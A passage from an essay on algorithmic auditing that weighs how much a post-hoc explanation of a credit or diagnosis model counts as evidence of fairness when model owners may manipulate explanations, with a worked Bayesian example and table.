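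They also argue that checking an explanation makes it unnecessary, because an examiner must be able to query the model to check that the explanation matches it, and could use the same access to test the model directly for discrimination. If society is unwilling to give the owner so much discretion, they see no solution except to ban such models and require simpler ones that people can read. They know of no research on whether simple models resist manipulation better.

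The argument for direct testing is persuasive for a credit model with a gender field. Changing the gender on real applications is a better way to find out whether gender alters the decision than any attribution the lender could supply. The test gives a definite answer even if nobody can say exactly how much of a rejection was due to gender, so the lack of a single true reason matters less here.

The argument is weaker when the examiner doesn't know what to test. A model with hundreds of inputs may discriminate through an unexpected combination of them, and a model that reads chest scans may rely on a hospital label in the corner of the image, which isn't listed as a separate input. An explanation can suggest where to look. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can, at best, identify some of the factors behind a decision, and that an examiner's own tests might resemble explanation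 methods. They mainly want the examiner to design and run the tests. The owner then can't choose a flattering method, though a retrained model or a filter could still mislead the examiner.

The opposing view is that an explanation can be evidence without being proof. Courts can likewise give some weight to testimony from witnesses who have an interest in the outcome. The weight an explanation deserves depends on how often owners of unfair models would produce the same one.

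### What a clean explanation is worth

Call an explanation clean if it gives gender almost no weight. Suppose that 90% of fair models and 10% of unmanipulated unfair models have clean explanations. A clean explanation is then nine times as likely from a fair model as from an unfair one, so a regulator who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being fair should now put it at 90%.

Now suppose that a share *m* of unfair owners manipulate, and that a manipulated model has a clean explanation with probability *s*. The ratio becomes

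$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\,(1-m)+s\,m}$$

If a fifth of unfair owners manipulate and *s* is 90%, the denominator is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the ratio is about 3.5 to 1. The explanation is still evidence of fairness, but much weaker evidence than before. The table shows other cases.

| Unfair owners who manipulate | Ratio when manipulation succeeds 90% of the time | Probability of fairness, starting from 50% | Ratio when manipulation succeeds 50% of the time |
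|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| A fifth | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 5 to 1 |
| Half | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 3 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.8 to 1 |

A clean explanation is almost worthless as evidence of fairness if every unfair model owner manipulates with 90% success, which is the situation Anders and Bordt warn about, but it is informative if few of them manipulate. Deterrence therefore matters to honest companies too, because a fair lender can't use a clean explanation to show that it is fair if unfair lenders can produce one just as easily. Even without deterring anyone, an auditor can restore some of the explanation's value by choosing the method and settings itself so that manipulation fails more often.

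The starting figures of 90% and 10% are invented, and some real explanations are much less informative. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. If fair and unfair models produced explanations that similar, the ratio would be close to 1 to 1 even without manipulation.

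An incriminating explanation, one that gives gender a large weight, deserves more attention. A lender has no motive to fake one, so manipulation doesn't add false accusations, but it can remove true ones and so make the rest weaker evidence. With the same figures, 90% of unfair models and 10% of fair ones have incriminating explanations if nobody manipulates, a ratio of 9 to 1 against the lender. If a fifth of the owners of unfair models manipulate with 90% success, 74% of unfair models still have one, and the ratio is 7.4 to 1. The ratio falls to 1 to 1 only if all of these owners manipulate, because then just 10% of unfair models have an incriminating explanation, the same share as fair models.

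That last figure depends on fair owners leaving their misleading explanations alone, though they have the same motive to remove them. If fair and unfair owners manipulate equally often, and only when their explanation is incriminating, manipulation removes the same share of incriminating explanations from both groups and the ratio stays at 9 to 1. An innocent lender can still receive an incriminating explanation, so a regulator should test the decisions directly before accusing a lender.
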